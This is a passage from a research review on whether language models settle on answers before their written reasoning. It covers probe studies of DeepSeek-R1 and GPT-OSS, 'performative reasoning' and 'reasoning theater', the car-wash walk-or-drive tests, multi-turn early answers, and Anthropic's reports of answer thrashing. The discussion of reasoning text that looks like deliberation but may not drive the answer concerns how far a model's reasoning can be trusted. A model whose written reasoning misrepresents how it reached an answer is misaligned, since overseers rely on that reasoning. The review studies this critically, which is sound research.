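*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether models use the information that probes can read from their activations. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, a probe could read information about a couplet's rhyme from the activation at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.1 70B, which continued to rely on the last word of the first line.

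Jacopin (2026) tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters in *Planning or Improvisation?*. In one Gemma 2 2B experiment, adding a feature for a rhyme word at the line break made that word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not reliably change the rhyme at the end. Replacing the whole activation at the line break in every layer produced the new rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change. Because Claude is probably much larger, Jacopin describes this as a limit on where the Claude result applies and does not claim to have refuted it.

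Planning at the line break is therefore not unique to Claude, but most of the open models tested do not seem to do it. Size alone can't explain the difference, because Gemma 2 9B showed the effect and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B showed almost none. Where a plan did exist, it covered only one line. The rhyme in Ma and Rui's couplets came about eight tokens after the line break, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its verdict.

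### Performance or useful checking

If R1 can state its answer at the start of its reasoning, the rest may be text that looks like deliberation but cannot change the answer, or it may be a useful check that happened to find no mistake. In both cases, a probe's confidence would stay high throughout.

Boppana and colleagues give an example of each pattern. When R1 was asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", it went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the same option stayed above 90% throughout. The researchers call this "likely performative reasoning", but R1 might have changed its answer if it had found a problem with that option.

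The other question asked for the output of a line of code in Python 3. R1's initial reasoning pointed to an answer that would have been right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. The answer was not locked in despite the high probe score, because R1 changed it at step 38, when its reasoning included the difference between the versions.

To look for this pattern more widely, the researchers had Gemini mark each step where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. They counted a response as highly confident if the probe stayed at 90% or more throughout. On MMLU-Redux, 215 of R1's 522 responses met this standard. They contained 0.020 marked steps per step of reasoning, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

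According to the paper's summary, such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief, but the figures show a difference of only about two to one. Part of that difference may come from how the researchers grouped the responses, because a response moves to the less confident group if a reconsideration lowers the probe's confidence below 90%. Grouping responses only by the probe's confidence at the start would avoid this problem.

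The timing of these steps did not consistently show whether the model's internal preference or its text changed first. On MMLU-Redux, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe as at other times, which could mean that its internal preference changed first. The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, written changes of direction sometimes seemed to come before shifts in the probe, and the results depended on the researchers' choice of thresholds.

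Backtracking steps such as "Wait" are more common when the answer is uncertain, which is evidence against treating all of them as performance. Some may still be performance, because they also appear in confident responses. A reconsideration that does not change the probe's output could be a habit of style or a check that the answer passed.

Stopping early gives a rough estimate of how much the remaining reasoning contributes to the answer. The researchers ended R1's reasoning once the probe was confident enough and used the probe's prediction as the answer. The paper's summary reports token reductions of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. The detailed results give reductions of 68% and 50%, with 97% of R1's original performance retained on each benchmark. Scalena and colleagues shortened reasoning by up to 55% by stopping at the commitment boundary.

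The omitted reasoning improved accuracy little on average, but some cases may have been like the Python question, where stopping as soon as the probe reached 90% would have kept R1's first, wrong answer.

The same problem affects attempts to train the extra text away. *Drop the Act* (2026) defines reasoning theater as the text a model writes after it can already give its eventual correct answer if forced to answer immediately. The method uses a probe to detect this text and adjusts the training reward to discourage it. Under this definition, a genuine check of a correct answer counts as theater. A fairer test would give the model questions that it first answers confidently but wrongly, then compare how often it corrects those answers with and without the later reasoning.

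## Case reports from chat models and conversations

Most of the experiments so far used questions that researchers designed to test an idea. A case report starts from a failure that someone noticed while using a model. One case is enough to show that a behaviour occurs, even a behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. But people share failures because they are striking, so case reports are a poor guide to how often models fail. They also rarely include the comparison needed to identify a cause.

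### Should you walk to the car wash?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a distance of 100 metres and varied the preceding instructions.

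| Instructions before the question | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 |
| Adviser, plus a reasoning template | 17 of 20 |
| Adviser, template and facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, plus further background | 20 of 20 |

The template made Claude describe the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. When the prompt had only the adviser role and the template, the task line matched the recommendation every time. The line was mainly about the car in the 17 correct responses, as in "Get your car to the car wash", and mainly about the person in the three wrong ones. The wording of the task may have determined the recommendation, or both may have followed from an earlier leaning. Prefilling the task line with each wording would distinguish between these explanations.

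When Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, Claude withdrew its wrong answer in 95% of the conversations that had begun without instructions. The question almost gave the answer away, so this shows only that Claude could change its first answer once someone pointed out the problem. Jo suggests that a wrong answer is harder to correct after a structured argument, but the evidence is limited. Only four responses that used the template without the further background were wrong, and Claude corrected two of them.

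### More thinking hardly helped a small model

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, using five of the original sets of instructions with thinking on and off. Of 210 responses, 194 wrongly recommended walking, 10 recommended driving and 6 gave no clear recommendation. Among the sampled responses, Qwen recommended walking 95% of the time with thinking off and 89% with it on. The adviser-and-template prompt that had worked well for Claude led Qwen to recommend walking every time.

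Thinking appeared to help much more in Jo's initial test, which limited responses to 1,024 tokens and counted unfinished responses as if the model had avoided the mistake. With thinking on, the share of wrong recommendations ranged from 45% to 95%, depending on the instructions. But 35 of these responses contained no recommendation, and 31 of those had stopped in the middle of the thinking. When Jo raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, no response was cut short and the range rose to 85–100%.

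With thinking on, Qwen wrote its reasoning before the recommendation, so the opening words of the visible reply can't have caused the error. Qwen may have chosen walking before it started to think, or its reasoning may have led to walking because it left out how the car would get to the car wash. In one response, the thinking weighed walking speed, weather and effort, and mentioned only briefly that the car might already be parked near the car wash. If the recommendation came from weighing those factors, the reasoning was incomplete but not a rationalization.

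Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to look for an earlier commitment. The oracle read Qwen's activations just before the recommendation in 22 responses and answered "walk" for 15 of them. It answered "walk" for only 4 of 23 unrelated prompts. However, it answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 responses that went on to recommend walking and for 5 of the 6 that recommended driving, so it did not distinguish between the two outcomes.

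Jo suggests that walking is Qwen's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it. The oracle may instead have detected that the question was about a short trip. The unrelated prompts were on subjects such as philosophy and recipes, so they could not rule this out. A better control would use questions that mention a short distance but that Qwen reliably answers with "drive".

The oracle's accuracy also depended heavily on how Jo worded the question. Given activations that included the written recommendation, it identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases when Jo asked whether the model would say walk or drive, but in only 2 of 16 when Jo asked what answer the model was going to give. Jo therefore describes the internal evidence as preliminary.

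### A prompt that seemed to put the conclusion first

In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested the template again on Claude Sonnet 4.6, without extended thinking. Jo put the template either in the original ten-line prompt or in a prompt of more than 60 lines from an interview-coaching program, and tried the long prompt with two job candidates' profiles.

| Prompt | Recommended driving | Mentioned that the car must be there |
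|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Long prompt, first profile | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Long prompt, second profile | 6 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics" for making Claude state a conclusion before it had worked through the template. In the main example, which comes from a separate manual test, Claude opened with "Short answer: Walk", filled in the template, noted that the user had to drive the car to the wash, and ended with "Drive your car to the wash."

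Jo describes the text after the opening as post-hoc rationalization, but that text gives reasons against the opening verdict and then retracts it. A user who read only the first line would still get the wrong advice, which is a good practical reason to put the reasoning first.

The failures in the table were mostly of a different kind: in 33 of the 40 long-prompt trials, Claude never mentioned that the car had to be there. The long prompt set a length of 30 to 60 words for most answers, which left little room to work through the template or correct a mistake. It also included an instruction to act as a job candidate and many rules about numbers and examples. Any of these could have lowered the score. The two long prompts differed only in the candidate's profile, so an instruction about order can't by itself explain why one produced six correct answers and the other none. A test of order would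 have to keep the rest of the prompt the same, as the earlier experiments on JSON fields did.

### A preference that exists before any reasoning

A simpler explanation is that the models give too much weight to the short distance. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias and quotes wrong answers from Gemini and DeepSeek. One answer describes the question as "trickier than it sounds" and then recommends walking.

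Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured the effect of distance in seven open-weight models, including Qwen3-8B. They added the word "Final:" after the question and compared the probabilities of the two answers, which is forced answering before any reasoning. Their measure of a model's preference for walking, s(d), is the log-odds of walking over driving when the distance is d. They calculated s at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that recognized that the car had to be at the car wash should prefer driving at every distance. Instead, the car-wash curve had nearly the same shape as the coffee curve and lay lower by a roughly constant amount:

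s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + c

For example, suppose a model's preference for walking to the coffee shop is 6 at 100 metres and 1 at 2 kilometres, and that c is −3. Its preference for walking to the car wash is then 3 at 100 metres, which gives walking a probability of about 95%, and −2 at 2 kilometres, which gives about 12%. The purpose of the trip affects the answer, but at short range the distance outweighs it.

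At 100 metres, six of the seven models preferred walking for all six versions of the car-wash question. They switched to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance, though the strength of its preference still varied with distance. It got the question right because it had only a weak preference for walking, even for a coffee shop 10 metres away.

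These models could therefore favour the wrong answer before writing a word, without anything in the response locking it in. The test doesn't show whether they would have changed the answer after reasoning. Jo's results suggest that Qwen3-8B rarely would.

### A correct answer can also mislead

*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) put the original 50-metre question to each model ten times. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, recommended driving every time, and 33 never did. GPT-5 gave this correct answer seven times, close to the 71.5% rate among 10,000 people asked the same question.

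Perplexity's Sonar model produced the same strange argument for driving and for walking. The argument was that walking burns calories, and that producing food to replace them causes more pollution than driving 50 metres. In the first trial, the output concluded from this that the user should drive. In ten later trials, it repeated the argument but recommended walking. The argument can't have determined the recommendation by itself, but the trials don't show what did, or when.

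Li and colleagues show that a model may give the right answer for the wrong reason. They wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small change, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, reversed the better choice. Claude Opus 4.6 always chose the more cautious option when it was needed, but also chose it 18% of the time when it wasn't. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 92% and 31%. For human raters, they were about 96% and 10%. A model that recommends driving to the car wash may therefore recommend driving whether or not the car is needed. One could test this by asking it whether to walk there to buy a gift card.

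Results from later in 2026 are patchy. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, a May post by the blogger chorrocks, counted 21 clear failures in 51 chats. In *I want to wash my car*, an undated poll by Opper, the company that published Wunderlich's test, 36 of 49 models chose walking. It is still unclear how the newest models of late 2026 answer. New versions of the question would now be a better test than the original, which has become well known. In another Opper poll, Sonar Pro recommended taking the car, but it also referred to the "AI car wash test" and listed models that pass it.

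### Early answers in long conversations

Chat users often reveal a task bit by bit, and a model may offer a full solution before it has all the details. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models from 2024 and 2025. In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model that answers at this point will say three hours. The user then adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, so the right answer is five hours.

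Across six kinds of task, models scored 39% lower on average when the simulated user revealed the details one at a time than when the first message contained them all. The scores of the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as the others'. For coding and maths, the researchers also grouped conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer.

| First full answer | Average score |
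|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

The other four tasks are missing because models nearly always attempted an answer in the first turn. Laban and colleagues report that every model scored higher when its first attempt came later, but their detailed results contain exceptions. DeepSeek-R1's score, for instance, fell from 66.4 in the fourth group to 50.2 in the last. The researchers suggest that early answers contain wrong assumptions, which the model then carries into later answers.

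Differences in available information confound the comparison between early and late first answers. A model that first answers near the end has almost all the details, much as it would with an ordinary question, while a model that answers at the start has to guess. Missing information at the first attempt doesn't fully explain a low final score, because the model can answer again once it has the details. But the models chose when to answer, and they may have answered early more often on harder problems.

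The simulation's stopping rule may also have widened the gap. Each conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer. If the researchers measured the timing of the first attempt relative to the actual length of the conversation, every conversation with a correct first attempt would fall in the last group, because that attempt ended it. The other groups would contain only conversations whose first attempt was wrong.

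A second experiment controls for information much better. After revealing the details one at a time, the simulated user repeated them all in a final message. This gave the model the same information as a complete list at the start would have, but its earlier answers were still in the conversation. These are the average scores on four tasks.

| Model | Complete list at the start | One detail at a time | One at a time, then all repeated |
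|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

Repeating the details recovered about half of the loss. Missing information can't explain the remaining gap of 14 to 18 points, so something earlier in the conversation must have lowered the score. Early answers are a plausible cause. When models reached a correct program through conversation, it was 27% longer on average than the correct programs they wrote when given all the details at once, perhaps because it still contained parts of earlier attempts. To isolate the effect of those attempts, researchers would have to delete only them from the conversation.

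Teja, Khan and colleagues give another reason for caution in *Composition, Not Conversation* (September 2026), a study of models that answer questions about images. They note that a drop in performance can come from the timing of information, difficulty combining fragments, or lost evidence. They split either the question into parts or the image into layers, each showing one object or the background. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

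| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete image and question | 55.9% |
| Question in parts over several turns | 53.3% |
| The same, then the complete question | 71.1% |
| All image layers in one turn | 42.6% |
| Image layers over several turns | 32.7% |
| The same, then the complete image | 70.8% |

Showing all the layers in one turn lowered accuracy by 13 points, even though the model had given no earlier answer that could influence it. Most of the loss in the layered conversations therefore came from splitting up the image. When the complete question or image arrived at the end, accuracy was higher than in the ordinary single-turn test, so the model's earlier text did not prevent a correct answer.

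The result varied by model. Splitting the question lowered the accuracy of the smaller Ministral-3-8B from 46.3% to 19.9%, and repeating it at the end raised accuracy to only 40.2%. The two studies also differ in ways that could affect recovery. Teja and colleagues, unlike Laban and colleagues, warned the models that information might arrive over several turns. They also used questions with short answers, which leave less earlier work to reuse than a long program does.

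### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a failure called answer thrashing. During training, Claude sometimes worked out one answer but kept writing another. In the published example, it correctly calculated the area of a triangle as 24, then repeatedly wrote 48, called this a mistake, and wrote 48 again. At one point in its reasoning it wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident." At the end of the response, it correctly derived 24 again but gave 48 as its final answer.

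The proposed cause is an error in the training data. The answer key for this problem listed 48, so training had rewarded Claude for that answer. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with such errors, and suggests that a memorized answer conflicted with correct reasoning.

Internal evidence supports this explanation for the triangle problem. Anthropic traced the written "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while Claude was processing the problem. An activation oracle applied to a token in the problem statement also described 48 as the standard answer. A traced path is stronger evidence than a probe score, but this is one striking transcript. Anthropic also does not report testing whether Claude answers 24 when the feature is removed. Each "48" already in the text may also have made the next one more likely, which could be tested by resampling from a prefix without the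 earlier 48s.

In the triangle case, Claude derived 24 and rejected 48 several times, yet still gave the wrong number, 48, as its final answer. This is strong evidence that a model can be drawn to an answer before it starts reasoning. It is a poor example of rationalization, however, because the reasoning did not defend 48. A model can therefore return to an early answer even when that answer has not shaped its reasoning.

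Anthropic later revised its explanation in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports that thrashing also affected things like variable names in code, where no wrong answer key was involved. Anthropic now thinks that memorized sequences in general can cause the problem. It estimates that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than with Opus 4.6. In most of those cases, the model eventually recovered and wrote the intended word or number. In some others, it returned an empty answer. Anthropic did not see this kind of distressed reasoning when people used Opus 4.6 in ordinary pilot tests, and expects thrashing to be rare outside training.
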